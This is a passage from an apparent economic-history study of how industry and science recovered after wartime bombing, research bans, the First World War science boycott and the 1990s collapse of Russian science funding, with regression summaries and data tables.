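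Japanese factory data from the end of the war show unusually clearly how much output fell because of direct hits and how much because of wider disruption. Davis and Weinstein take the data from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a large official study of the raids' effects. By July 1945, output at factories that bombs had hit was down by almost three-quarters from its peak in October 1944. It was down by just over half at undamaged factories in bombed cities, and by a quarter in cities without raids. Being in a bombed city therefore reduced an undamaged factory's output by about 25 percentage points, and a direct hit reduced it by about as much again.

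Davis and Weinstein attribute the effect on undamaged factories to the loss of their suppliers. In the area around Tokyo, Kawasaki and Yokohama, raids destroyed 73% of plants with 100 workers or fewer. The Mitsubishi steelworks in Nagasaki almost stopped making electric steel after a raid on the city destroyed the firm that supplied its carbon electrodes. Damaged railways and power lines are a less likely explanation in Japan than in Germany. Between 1935 and 1945 Japan lost 34% of its industrial machinery and 81% of its ships, but only 7% of its railways and 11% of its power stations.

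These losses explain why the level of output could recover quickly. When most of a fall in output comes from idle plant, restoring a few missing inputs raises production by far more than one would expect from the size of the repairs.

### Did bombed Japanese cities recover?

Economists have also used the raids on Japan to test whether damage to particular places lasted. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) studied the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965. In the 66 cities that American bombers targeted, the raids destroyed almost half of all buildings, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of the population homeless. But about 80% of the cities in the sample were virtually untouched, so the bombed cities can be compared with them.

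The test asks whether cities that shrank during the war grew faster afterwards. Leaving out the control variables, it is:

$$s_{1960} - s_{1947} = a + b\,(s_{1947} - s_{1940}) + \varepsilon$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of a city's share of the national population, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. If $b$ is 0, a city never regains the share it lost, and if $b$ is −1, it regains all of it.

The 1947 population appears on both sides of this equation, so errors in measuring it can bias the estimate of $b$. If the 1947 census missed some of a city's inhabitants, both the wartime loss and the later recovery would look too large, which would push $b$ towards −1. Davis and Weinstein avoided this bias by using only the part of the wartime change that they could predict from the number of people killed or missing and the number of buildings destroyed.

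They estimated $b$ at −1.05, so the typical city had regained its share by 1960. When they allowed for cities' different prewar growth rates, which brings the test closer to trend recovery, they estimated −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965. Hiroshima took somewhat longer than other cities. Government rebuilding grants explain little of the recovery. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when those cities grew by 55% to 96%.

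People may return to a city because it is home, even if its industries have gone. The 2008 study therefore looked at manufacturing output, divided into eight industries, in 114 cities that had produced 64% of Japan's manufactures in 1938. The damage varied a lot between industries in the same city. In Nagoya, machinery output fell by more than 35% relative to the national industry between 1938 and 1948, while ceramics rose by 21%. If a large enough shock could permanently push an industry out of a city, the worst-hit industries should have stayed below their old shares while the others recovered.

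Davis and Weinstein found no such pattern. Among the ten cities that lost the most buildings per head, the median city's share of national manufacturing fell by nearly 25% between 1938 and 1948, and the median gain between 1948 and 1969 was 40%. In the regressions, $b$ was −0.74 for a city's total manufacturing, an estimate too imprecise to rule out full recovery. For single industries it was −0.66, which does rule out full recovery, but without Hiroshima it was −0.75 and full recovery could not be ruled out. The typical bombed industry probably regained between two-thirds and all of its lost share within about 24 years of the war.

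*The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) reconstructs how many people lived in each of 174 blocks of Hiroshima, averaging 0.32 square kilometres, before and after the bombing. The bomb killed nearly everyone within a kilometre of the point below the explosion and destroyed almost every building within two. The city's population fell from about 350,000 to 137,000 by November 1945. The centre was the most crowded part of the city in 1936 and the emptiest after the bombing, but by 1950 the old pattern had returned.

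Their regression suggests that by 1950 blocks had made up about 71% of their relative losses, or as much as 90% in versions that allow for differences in location and look only at blocks near the centre. These percentages may be too high, because Takeda and Yamagishi had only coarser population figures for 1945 to 1950 and estimated the numbers for single blocks using building damage. Errors in the 1945 estimates would exaggerate the recovery, for the reason just given. But the centre's change from nearly empty to crowded is probably too large for such errors to explain.

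All three studies define recovery narrowly. The first two measure a city's share of the national total, and the third measures how people were spread across Hiroshima, adjusting for the city's size. Like the comparisons of German departments, these measures miss any loss that all places share. By 1950, people were spread across Hiroshima as before, but the city didn't return to its pre-war growth path until about twenty years after the bombing.

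The studies disagree about why the cities recovered. Davis and Weinstein's first study stresses permanent advantages of location, such as a harbour or a large plain. Takeda and Yamagishi found that such features do not explain why Hiroshima's centre recovered, since most of the city is flat and close to water. In their model, people want to live and work where many others do, so the centre was worth returning to as long as enough people expected others to return. The model also allows an outcome in which nobody expects this and the centre stays empty.

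That second outcome occurs only in the model, whose main parameters come from data for 1955 to 1975, after the recovery. Still, it is a reason not to treat the Japanese results as a general rule. After the bombing, people still agreed on where the city centre was, and landowners kept their property rights. A disaster that made people doubt that anyone would return might do more lasting damage, even if it destroyed fewer buildings.

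### Skills, coal and foreign licences

Recovery on this scale needed people who knew how to run the factories. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued that, in the long run, the size and skills of the workforce determine what a country can produce. A war can push output far below that limit by destroying or idling workplaces, but as long as the skills survive, output can grow unusually fast until there are enough workplaces again.

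West Germany fits this account well. Its firms had made large enough profits during the war to keep their skilled workers even when there was little to produce. Returning soldiers and refugees from further east raised the population to almost 20% above its 1939 level. The Soviet government preserved some of the country's industrial skills by sending about 1,500 large factories east by rail in 1941, often with their workers, before the German army arrived.

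The war damaged the skills of Germans who were still children. *Children of War* (Akbulut-Yuksel, 2009) compared Germans who were of school age during the war with those born between 1951 and 1960, in regions with more and less bomb damage. The destruction reduced the wartime children's schooling by 0.4 years on average, and by 1.2 years in the worst-hit cities. As adults they earned about 6% less. Industrial output recovered anyway, partly because these children were a small part of the workforce in 1950.

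Restoring coal and transport brought idle factories back into use, but it could only return an economy to the technology of the early 1940s. To reach the frontier, West Germany and Japan also needed technology that other countries had developed in the meantime. They could sometimes acquire it quickly, as Japan did with the transistor, the small electronic switch that replaced the vacuum tube. Bell Laboratories in the United States invented it in December 1947. A small Tokyo company founded in 1946, later renamed Sony, obtained a licence in the early 1950s and sold its first transistor radio in August 1955, ten months after the first American one went on sale. In 1957 Leo Esaki, a physicist at the company, discovered a new type of semiconductor device, for which he later shared a Nobel Prize. The company had gone from licensing a technology to adding to it within a few years, while Japan's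 manufacturing as a whole, on Davis and Weinstein's dating, was still below its wartime peak.

Steel took longer because it needs much larger investments. The basic oxygen furnace blows pure oxygen onto molten iron and makes a batch of steel in less than an hour, while the older open-hearth furnace takes most of a working day. An Austrian company in Linz began using it commercially in 1952, and Japan had its first in 1957. By 1970 Japanese firms made about four-fifths of their steel this way, compared with about half in the United States, partly because Japan was building so much new capacity, while American firms had to decide whether to scrap open-hearth furnaces that still worked.

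A country that has to build new plants anyway can choose the newest design, as long as someone is selling it. But neither case shows that destruction is good for technology. American firms would have been worse off if they had lost their furnaces to bombing in 1952.

### How much was reconstruction and how much was catch-up?

Economic historians disagree about which of these processes drove the boom of the 1950s. Some, including Jánossy and the German historian Werner Abelshauser, say it was mostly reconstruction. They argue that the war pushed output below its long-run path, and that growth was fast because output was returning to that path. They point out that the countries whose output had fallen furthest between 1938 and 1950 tended to grow fastest afterwards. Others emphasize catch-up growth. Germany had been less productive than Britain long before 1939, with less capital per worker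 and more people on small farms, so it could grow quickly by adding capital and moving people off those farms. The economist Peter Temin found that, across Western Europe, countries with a larger share of their workers in agriculture grew faster.

A third explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson, is that defeat broke up the cartels and interest groups that had held the economy back. Eichengreen and Ritschl find little support for it. West Germany soon restored collective bargaining and workplace co-determination, and kept much of the regulation of the 1930s. They think this stability helped the recovery.

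The growth figures support the reconstruction explanation in the main dispute. West Germany's capital stock grew by about 6% a year in the 1950s. With the exponent of one-third in the equation above, this accounts for only 2 of the nearly 8 percentage points of yearly growth, and doubling the exponent would bring that to 4. Britain's capital stock grew by 4% a year, so the difference in investment explains less than one point of the gap between the two countries. Most of the rest must come from $A$, which had just fallen by two-thirds in Germany and so had much ground to recover.

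This is convincing for the late 1940s, when $A$ grew by 15 to 20% a year, because no country could import technology that fast. It is less convincing for the later 1950s, because $A$ rises both when a railway reopens and when a firm licenses a better process, and the calculation does not separate the two. Catch-up probably mattered too. German output per hour of work was always below 75% of Britain's before 1950, but it reached the British level in the 1960s. Repairing war damage alone would not have raised Germany to a position relative to Britain that it had never held before.

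Most plausibly, therefore, reconstruction was the main source of growth until the early 1950s, reconstruction and catch-up both contributed for the rest of the decade, and catch-up drove growth after 1960. Carlin's results fit this, since catch-up helps explain German growth well from 1960 to 1973 but leaves some of the earlier growth unexplained.

The distinction matters for estimating how long other recoveries would take. If reconstruction accounts for most of the return to the old level, a country could rebuild that much with its own surviving workers and machines even if no other country were more advanced, though it would take longer.

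### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb, then one of the most advanced technologies in the world, while much of the country was still in ruins. It tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after the United States tested the world's first on 16 July 1945. In 1946 and 1947, a famine killed many hundreds of thousands of Soviet citizens. So a country's general recovery can be a poor guide to when it reaches a particular technological milestone.

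One reason was the priority Stalin gave the programme. After the American bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he put it under a special committee headed by Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief. The committee could take scientists, prison labour, metals and electricity from the rest of the economy. The Soviet Union also still had excellent nuclear physicists, including Igor Kurchatov, who directed the scientific work. His team started the country's first nuclear reactor in December 1946, four years after the first American one.

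The other reason was foreign information. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union closely based the device it tested in 1949 on that design. Soviet scientists tested an improved design of their own in September 1951, so copying the American one probably brought the first test forward by two years at most. They still needed uranium and plutonium, and building the mines, reactors and chemical plants to produce these took up much of the four years.

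However, the Soviet Union also knew from August 1945 that a bomb was possible. A government without that knowledge might not have spent so much on the project during a famine. The benefit of knowing is hard to express in years, and the Soviet Union had it only because the United States had already built a bomb.

The bomb also shows that one breakthrough is weak evidence about the state of an economy. The Soviet programme concentrated scarce resources on a single goal, which left people elsewhere in the country with worse housing and less food. In the delay formula, $g$ can be close to 1, or even above it, for one favoured technology while it is far below 1 for everything else.

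### What the undamaged United States supplied

The war had a very different effect on research in the United States, which suffered almost no physical damage at home. The government's Office of Scientific Research and Development, founded in 1941, paid universities and companies to work on radar, medicines and other military technology. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) found that places with more of these contracts in a field of technology produced more patents in that field than places with fewer, for decades after the contracts ended.

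An early gain attracted more researchers and firms, almost the reverse of what happened to the German departments that lost scientists in 1933, where an early loss drove them away. The comparison has the same weakness as the German one, because some of the extra invention in the favoured places may have moved there from other parts of the country.

American research expanded and kept advancing technology while Germany and Japan were in ruins, so they had more to copy afterwards. The United States also helped with the more basic stages of recovery. In 1946 and 1947, ships carried American coal across the Atlantic because the Ruhr could not supply enough. According to a commentary on VoxEU, the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe, aimed to use German industry to rebuild the rest of the continent.

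The Japanese government had to pay for the American occupation, so until 1948 it transferred more to the United States than it received in aid. Davis and Weinstein describe the aid after that as small. Access to American patents and customers probably mattered more to Japan's recovery. Sony, for example, could license the transistor from an American company and sell its radios to American families.

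The Soviet Union had a more hostile relationship with the United States after 1945, but it still relied on American work for its atomic bomb. The engineers in Linz who developed the Austrian steel furnace also built on work from an undamaged country, the trials that Robert Durrer carried out in neutral Switzerland in 1948.

If every industrial country had been in Germany's position in 1945, there would have been no foreign coal to cover the shortage and no transistor to license. Even regaining the old level of production would probably have taken longer than the five years it took West German industry or the three it took Soviet steel. It is hard to say how much longer, because an undamaged United States doesn't guarantee a fast recovery. The United States was also undamaged after the First World War, but Germany had no comparable boom in the 1920s.

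## Research bans, seized equipment and broken contact between countries

Most of the German and Japanese factories that stood idle in 1945 lacked coal, parts or transport, but some laboratories were idle because the victors had banned their research. The scientists were still alive and many of their buildings were usable, but the research could not resume until governments lifted the ban. Even without a ban, a field can fail to recover if its scientists cannot find out what colleagues abroad have discovered.

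### How Japan lost its cyclotrons

A cyclotron accelerates charged particles in a spiral between the poles of a large magnet and fires them at a target, so that physicists can study atomic nuclei. Japan had one about five years after the American physicist Ernest Lawrence invented the machine. *History of Accelerator Developments in Japan* (Hirao, 2001) dates the first beam to 1937, at Riken, a research institute in Tokyo. Osaka University followed in 1938. Riken built a much larger cyclotron with a 200-ton magnet, which produced a usable beam of 9 million electronvolts (MeV) in February 1944. Kyoto University had finished only the magnet of a fourth machine when the war ended.

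On the morning of 24 November 1945, US Army engineers began dismantling the cyclotrons in Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka at the same time, according to Low (2006), in *Accelerators and politics in postwar Japan*. They threw the parts into the sea. (Hirao dates the removals in Osaka and Kyoto to December.)

The order to destroy the cyclotrons resulted from confusion among American officials. Tanaka (2013), in *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy*, reconstructs the sequence from American files. On 15 October Yoshio Nishina, who led nuclear physics at Riken, asked the occupation headquarters for permission to use his cyclotron, and he got it two days later. On 31 October Washington told headquarters to seize all equipment related to atomic energy and allow no research on it. Headquarters asked what this meant for the cyclotrons, and on 10 November the War Department told headquarters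 to destroy them. Low traces this reply to the office of Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project, who had asked a member of his staff to "secure" the machines. American scientists protested loudly, and in December the Secretary of War admitted that the order had been a mistake.

The ban stayed in place after the apology, although American advisers had opposed it from the start. In September 1945 Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had inspected Japan's wartime research and recommended allowing basic nuclear physics under supervision. In August 1946 the United States proposed this to the Far Eastern Commission, the eleven-country body that set occupation policy. The other members refused. The Australian and New Zealand delegates thought it far too early, and the Soviet delegates suspected the Americans of wanting to draw Japan into their own research.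 On 30 January 1947 the Commission banned all Japanese research on atomic energy, basic or applied. The United States had a veto, but Tanaka argues that it preferred a joint decision so that the other members would share responsibility for the ban. Formal controls lasted until the peace treaty took effect in April 1952.

For much of this time, Japanese physicists also had to guess what the rules were. The only order headquarters had published by early 1946 forbade the large-scale separation of radioactive materials. The wider bans were secret, so headquarters had to rely on the scientists' restraint. This approach seems to have worked, since Low reports that they avoided anything that might look like a violation.

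### From permission to new machines

Lawrence visited Japan in 1951 and asked the occupation authorities to let its physicists build a cyclotron again. Officials hesitated, partly because the country was poor. But Lawrence knew that Riken still had a spare magnet from before the war, which would keep the cost down, and he persuaded them. They gave permission about a year before the treaty.

Riken's successor finished a small cyclotron in 1952, according to Low, or in 1953, according to Hirao's conference dinner speech, *The History of Cyclotrons in Japan*. The cyclotron contributed little to nuclear physics. The institute, which now supported itself by selling penicillin, used it to make medical isotopes and study plastics. Osaka completed a cyclotron for nuclear research in 1954, using surviving power supplies, and Kyoto completed one in 1955.

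The date of level recovery depends on the measure used. Japan recovered by energy in 1954, nine years after the dismantling, when Osaka's new cyclotron reached 13 MeV, more than Riken's old one. This comparison is rough, because the energy depends on which particles a machine accelerates. Recovery by size came in 1957, when the Institute for Nuclear Study, a new laboratory in Tokyo open to physicists from all over Japan, completed a cyclotron slightly larger than the Riken machine that had been dumped in Tokyo Bay.

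By then, leading research had moved to higher-energy accelerators. A cyclotron at Berkeley was producing pions, short-lived particles involved in the force that holds nuclei together, by about 1949. The first Japanese accelerator with enough energy to make them began operating in December 1961. Japan's lag behind the United States had grown from about five years, with its first cyclotron, to about twelve.

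Catching up with the leading countries took still longer. Hirao wrote in 2001 that Japanese accelerators had reached an international level only "in recent years", although he credits some earlier machines with world firsts. In his dinner speech, he called the ring cyclotron that Riken had just finished in 1986 the world's biggest. The ban cannot explain all of this delay. Japanese physicists submitted a plan for a large proton accelerator in 1962, ten years after the controls ended, and the machine did not reach its full energy until December 1976. Low describes how a shortage of money, rivalry between groups of physicists and student unrest held it up. The war and the ban more plausibly explain the delay up to about 1961, though poverty would have slowed experimental physics in those years even without the ban.

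Permission to resume research also did not bring back equipment suppliers. Seishi Kikuchi, who had led the Osaka cyclotron group before the war, visited Cornell University between 1950 and 1952. He reported that American companies were competing to sell the best particle counters, while Japanese researchers often had to make their own. He concluded that Japan would have to excel in many related industries before its nuclear physics could match what he had seen.

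### Theoretical physics in the same years

Theorists, who needed almost no equipment, flourished. Yoichiro Nambu, later a Nobel laureate, lived for three years after the war in a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, sleeping on a straw mattress on his desk. *A History of Nobel Physicists from Wartime Japan* (Nambu, 1998) describes the work that went on around him.

The leading figure, Sin-itiro Tomonaga, was working on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and electrons interact. Many of the theory's calculations gave infinity as the answer. In 1943 he published a new formulation in which each particle has its own time coordinate as well as its own position. After the war he and his students used it to develop renormalization, a method for removing the infinities. In September 1947 Tomonaga read in *Newsweek* that two American physicists had measured a tiny energy difference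 between two states of the hydrogen atom that theory predicted would have equal energy. His group soon calculated the difference, at almost the same time as Julian Schwinger at Harvard. Tomonaga and Schwinger shared the 1965 Nobel Prize with Richard Feynman. The physicist Freeman Dyson judged Tomonaga's school "in some respects ahead of anything existing elsewhere at that time".

Theorists and experimentalists were both hungry, badly housed and cut off from the rest of the world, but only the experimentalists had lost their machines and their permission to work. Hunger and isolation were therefore probably not the main reasons experimental nuclear physics stopped. The comparison is limited, though, because it rests on two exceptional theorists, Tomonaga and Hideki Yukawa, who had both trained before the war. Yukawa won Japan's first Nobel Prize in 1949 for a prediction he had published in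 1935. The ban may also have pushed students who would have become experimentalists into theory, in which case some of theory's success came from people the banned field lost.

The theorists also suffered from their isolation. Japanese citizens could not send mail abroad until May 1948 or import Western science books until 1949, according to Low, and foreign travel was almost impossible before then. In 1942 Shoichi Sakata and Takeshi Inoue suggested that a particle known from cosmic rays was a decay product of the one Yukawa had predicted. They were right, but they published in a Japanese journal during the war, and a group in Britain found the decay independently in 1947.

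### The split in world science after 1914

The best measurements of the harm done by broken contact come from the First World War. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the split between the Allies and the Central Powers (chiefly Germany and Austria-Hungary) that began in 1914. The split outlasted the four-year war because Allied scientists organised a boycott, which lasted more than seven years, until June 1926. They kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and out of about half of those held in 1924 and 1925.

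Journals stopped arriving on time as well. Librarians at Harvard stamped each issue with the date it came in, so the researchers could measure the delay. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. It still took 100 days in the early 1920s, but by 1927 it was arriving almost as quickly as before the war. The main French journal never took longer than about two months.

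To see whether scientists lost track of each other's work, Iaria and colleagues identified the country of each author and each cited author for papers published in 160 leading journals from 1905 to 1930. They did this partly with two worldwide directories of professors, for 1900 and 1914, with more than 60,000 entries. They then counted how many references to research from the previous five years were to work from the author's own country, from other countries on the same side, and from the enemy side.

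After 1914 the enemy's share of references fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a reduction of 85%. It is easy to misread this figure. It measures the gap between two shares, and the gap widens both when citations to the enemy fall and when citations to home research rise. (By the same method, citations to the best 1% of enemy papers fell by 131%, which no share can do by itself.) The yearly estimates make it possible to recover the shares themselves. Before the war the enemy's share was 0.35 below the home share $h$, and the share of friendly foreign countries was 0.47 below it. Since the three add up to about one,

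$$h + (h - 0.35) + (h - 0.47) = 1$$

so $h$ was about 0.61 and the enemy's share about 0.26. At the low point around 1919 the gaps were 0.71 and 0.64, which puts the enemy's share at about 0.07 and the home share at 0.78. Citations to recent enemy research therefore fell by roughly 70% at worst, and scientists replaced them almost entirely with work from their own country.

Ignorance of enemy research explains this better than hostility does, because scientists went on citing enemy papers from before the war as much as ever. The two sides also drifted apart in what they studied. The researchers used a program that recognises related terms to compare paper titles, which became less similar to those of recent enemy papers. The similarity began to return in the 1920s but did not regain its pre-war level before 1930. Papers from neutral countries showed neither change.

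### What the lost contact cost

Scientists could in principle have done just as well with research from home. To test this, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best work with fields that had not. American biochemists had leaned heavily on Germany, while American biologists had mostly used American and British research. The sample contains 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, followed from 1905 to 1930. Leaving out several controls, the regression is:

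$$Y_{it} = \beta\,(R_i \times P_t) + \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$Y_{it}$ is the number of papers scientist $i$ produced in year $t$, in standard deviations. $R_i$ is the share of pre-war references in the scientist's field and country that were to papers from enemy countries in the top 1% by later citations. $P_t$ is 1 after 1914 and 0 before. $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between scientists, and $\lambda_t$ accounts for changes that affected everyone in the same year.

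They estimated $\beta$ at −1.73. The results imply that $R$ was about six percentage points higher for American biochemistry than for biology, so biochemists' output fell by $1.73 \times 0.06 \approx 0.10$ standard deviations relative to biologists'. That is about 0.15 papers a year, or a third of their output. When the researchers defined the frontier more loosely, as the top 3% or 5% of papers, $\beta$ was less than half as large, so losing access to the very best papers seems to have caused most of the decline.

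The quality of the work fell too. Before the war, a scientist in a field like American biochemistry had about a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination, and the estimated fall was as large as that whole chance. This result is fragile because only 234 people in the sample were nominees. To measure the effect on technology, the researchers searched 2.5 million American patents for words that a scientist had been the first to use in a title, such as "magnetron", the device later used in radar. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's best research introduced fewer words that turned up in patents 15 to 30 years later, with a fall of about 0.05 standard deviations for biochemists.

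War disrupts research in many other ways, so the researchers checked the obvious ones. The results held when they left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also found no sign in more than 6,500 obituaries that the affected scientists had died in unusual numbers. The pattern also appeared within the United States, where there was no fighting. The comparison with scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries is weaker evidence. Those scientists should have lost less, and their estimated loss was about half as large, but in the main version of the test a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in seven.

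The affected scientists had not caught up by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. A loss of one-third over sixteen years equals about five normal years of work per scientist. But the study follows only people who had posts in 1914, and the youngest of them were well into middle age by 1930. If students trained in the 1920s read German journals as easily as their teachers once had, American biochemistry could have recovered even though those teachers did not, much as bombed German departments recovered by replacing their staff. The losses are also measured relative to other scientists, so they are compatible with Griffith's finding that the world's yearly output of cited work returned to trend after the First World War.

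### Allied controls in Germany

The Allies treated German research more leniently than Japanese research after 1945, although German physicists had got much further towards a bomb. A law of 29 April 1946 allowed basic research that did not need mainly military facilities, and Tanaka notes that this covered most basic nuclear physics. Applied research in nuclear physics, aerodynamics, and rocket and jet propulsion remained forbidden. The Allies relaxed the rules for West Germany in stages and ended them on 5 May 1955, when the country became sovereign and joined NATO.

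They also took equipment and people. American forces shipped a supersonic wind tunnel from Bavaria to Maryland, and France took the parts of a huge unfinished one from the Austrian Alps. About 1,600 German specialists went to the United States over the following years, including Wernher von Braun and much of his rocket team. On 22 October 1946 Soviet troops rounded up more than 2,000 others with their families and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. Most of those returned during the 1950s, while many who had gone to the United States stayed.

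German aircraft makers faced all of these problems at once. They could not legally build powered aircraft for ten years, and some turned to other products. Messerschmitt, which had built the first jet fighter to enter service, was making three-wheeled cars in 1953. West Germany's first civil jet, a small business aircraft called the Hansa Jet, flew in 1964 with American engines. The country became a leading airliner builder again only as a partner in Airbus, whose first aircraft flew in 1972.

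Most chemical research was legal in postwar Germany, although the Allies broke up IG Farben, the giant chemical company, and banned synthetic fuel and rubber until about 1951. In 1953 Karl Ziegler, working at an institute in the Ruhr, discovered catalysts that make a tough form of polyethylene at low pressure. Chemical companies around the world licensed the process, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it ten years later. The discovery put German chemistry back at the frontier in at least one important area while German aircraft designers were still waiting for permission to start work.

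The ban probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Aircraft makers depended on military orders, which a disarmed country could not place, and they lost more of their leading engineers to foreign governments. Their technology also changed faster. During the ten-year ban, jets replaced propellers in most air forces, so the industry had changed by the time the engineers came back.

### Ten years after the ban

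In November 1945 the occupation authorities banned all Japanese aviation, including aeronautical research and teaching. The ban lasted until 1952. Some aircraft engineers moved to the railways, where they helped design the high-speed trains that began running in 1964. Japan's first post-war airliner, the YS-11, flew in 1962 with British engines.

| Field | Years banned | From permission to a first simple machine | From permission to a more advanced one |
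|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experiments, Japan | About 6 | 1 to 2 years (small cyclotron) | 10 years (accelerator able to make pions) |
| Aircraft, Japan | About 7 | Less than a year (light aircraft) | 10 years (YS-11 airliner) |
| Aircraft, West Germany | 10 | About a year (light aircraft) | 9 years (Hansa Jet) |

The numbers in the last column agree partly by luck, since other milestones, such as Japan's 1958 flight of a jet trainer of its own design, would give different numbers. Still, rebuilding to a fairly advanced level took about as long as the ban or longer, so counting only the years of the ban would miss at least half of the setback in the two Japanese cases.

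The ban lasted as long as it did mainly for political reasons, not scientific ones. In 1945 the Americans' own advisers thought basic nuclear research in Japan was safe, but it stayed illegal for diplomatic reasons. The controls on both countries ended when the United States wanted them as allies against the Soviet Union, and might have lasted much longer without the Cold War.

Recovery time after the bans depended on how much a country could buy and whether its teams had stayed together. West Germany had its first research reactor running near Munich in October 1957, two years after the controls ended, because an American company supplied it. Experimental physicists in Japan had to make much of their equipment themselves. In East Germany, a group of aircraft engineers who had worked together in the Soviet Union returned in 1954 and flew a four-engined jet airliner in December 1958, more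 than five years before West Germany's Hansa Jet flew. The airliner was a commercial failure and the government cancelled it in 1961, but the speed of its development suggests that a team kept together abroad loses less expertise than one scattered among other jobs at home. A longer ban would therefore probably have slowed the rebuilding as well as delaying it, as more engineers retired or settled into other work.

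## Russian science after the Soviet state stopped paying for it

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its scientists lost most of their funding. They included some of the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists in the world, and they still had their institutes and instruments. Their laboratories had not been bombed, and their research had not been banned. But about 97% of the money for Soviet science had come from the state budget at the end of the 1980s, according to *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002). Within a few years Russia, which inherited most of the institutes, was spending only a quarter as much on research as before. Soviet steel output had recovered three years after the Second World War, but Russian research spending was still well below its Soviet level in 2019.

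### How far money and staff fell

*Research and Development in Russia* (Boesman, 1998), a report for the US Congress, gives the official figures for research and development (R&D). Dividing the spending by the number of researchers and technicians gives spending per head.

| Year | R&D spending, billions of 1989 roubles | Share of GDP | Researchers and technicians | Spending per head, 1989 roubles | Advanced degrees awarded |
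|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10.9 | 2.03% | 1,227,000 | 8,900 | 35,117 |
| 1991 | 7.3 | 1.43% | 1,079,000 | 6,800 | 35,040 |
| 1992 | 3.2 | 0.74% | 985,000 | 3,200 | 29,612 |
| 1993 | 3.1 | 0.77% | 779,000 | 4,000 | 19,790 |
| 1994 | 2.9 | 0.84% | 641,000 | 4,500 | 16,149 |
| 1995 | 2.4 | 0.73% | 620,000 | 3,900 | 14,313 |
| 1996 | 2.6 | 0.86% | 573,000 | 4,500 | 15,054 |

Spending fell by 71% in two years, while the number of staff took six years to fall by half. Spending per head was therefore lowest in 1992, at little more than a third of its 1990 level. By 1996 it had risen to half the 1990 level, but only because people left faster than the budget shrank.

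The shrinking economy explains only part of the fall. The table implies that GDP dropped by about 44% between 1990 and 1996, so science funding would have dropped by 44%, not 76%, if it had kept its 2.03% share of GDP. The rest of the fall came from the cut in that share. About three-quarters of Soviet R&D had been military, and the new government was disarming. Boesman reports that by 1996 Russia was producing major weapons at 13% of the 1991 rate. Scientists also had little power to resist the cuts. Dezhina and Graham note that striking miners and discontented soldiers worried the government much more than researchers' protest meetings did.

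Institutes did not even receive all the money budgeted for them. In 1996 the Academy of Sciences, which ran most of the country's basic research, got about 78% of its allocation, and the new Russian Foundation for Basic Research got 37%.

These statistics leave out large sums from abroad, and specialists doubt their accuracy, especially for military work. Soviet R&D was also wasteful by many accounts, so useful research may have fallen by less than the 76% cut in spending. But the fall was so large that better statistics would probably not change the overall picture.

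The number of R&D staff stopped falling in 1998, at 44% of its 1990 level. Spending grew again after 2000, by about 3% a year on average, but in 2019 it was still only 61% of its 1989 level. At that growth rate it would not return to its 1989 level until about 2035, so even level recovery would take 46 years.

### From unpaid salaries to missing students

The government had freed prices, so heating and electricity cost much more. Institute directors tried to protect salaries by buying almost no new equipment, and they also let journal subscriptions lapse. Their existing instruments went out of date. At the rate assumed in the earlier example of the burned laboratory, the instruments would have lost half their value in ten years.

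Scientists' salaries collapsed. Pay in science soon ranked tenth among eleven branches of the Russian economy, ahead of only culture and the arts. For *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli interviewed scientists from several former Soviet republics, and some remembered earning about $7 a month. Others went without pay for long periods.

Many scientists therefore found other work. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that ten left science for another job in Russia for every one who emigrated. The ratio is uncertain because estimates of emigration vary widely, from 7,000 to 40,000 researchers for 1993 to 1996. Over those four years the number of researchers and technicians fell by about 412,000. That is between 10 and 59 departures for each emigrant, although some of the people who left must have retired or died. Even by the highest estimate, emigration accounts for only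 about a tenth of the loss.

The official staff numbers probably understate the damage, because many people kept institute posts while earning their living elsewhere. Dezhina and Graham mention a guess that only about a tenth of researchers worked full time in science, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

Between 1991 and 1993, the number of researchers fell by 31% in industrial research and 35% in universities, but by only 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences. Young researchers left in disproportionate numbers, and the share of researchers under 40 fell from about a third to a quarter between 1994 and 1998. The typical emigrant in 1992 or 1993 was a man between 31 and 45 with a doctorate, often in theoretical work. Only 20 to 40% of those who emigrated in these years stayed in science abroad.

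The number of advanced degrees awarded fell by 59% between 1990 and 1995, so fewer people were trained to replace the scientists who left. *Scientific brain drain and human capital formation* (Ganguli, 2013) compared regions and scientific fields, and found that those with more emigration had fewer doctoral admissions, students and graduates. The opposite was possible in principle, since the chance of a job abroad might have made a Russian doctorate more attractive.

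She suggests that students may have had nobody to supervise them, or that the emigrants may have helped them do their doctorates abroad. In the first case the world lost future scientists, while in the second only Russia did. The fields with the worst prospects may also have lost both professors and students for the same reasons, without either loss causing the other. But a causal link is more plausible because Waldinger found a similar pattern in Germany, where departments that lost scientists in 1933 had trouble attracting good successors.

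### Counting papers across the break-up

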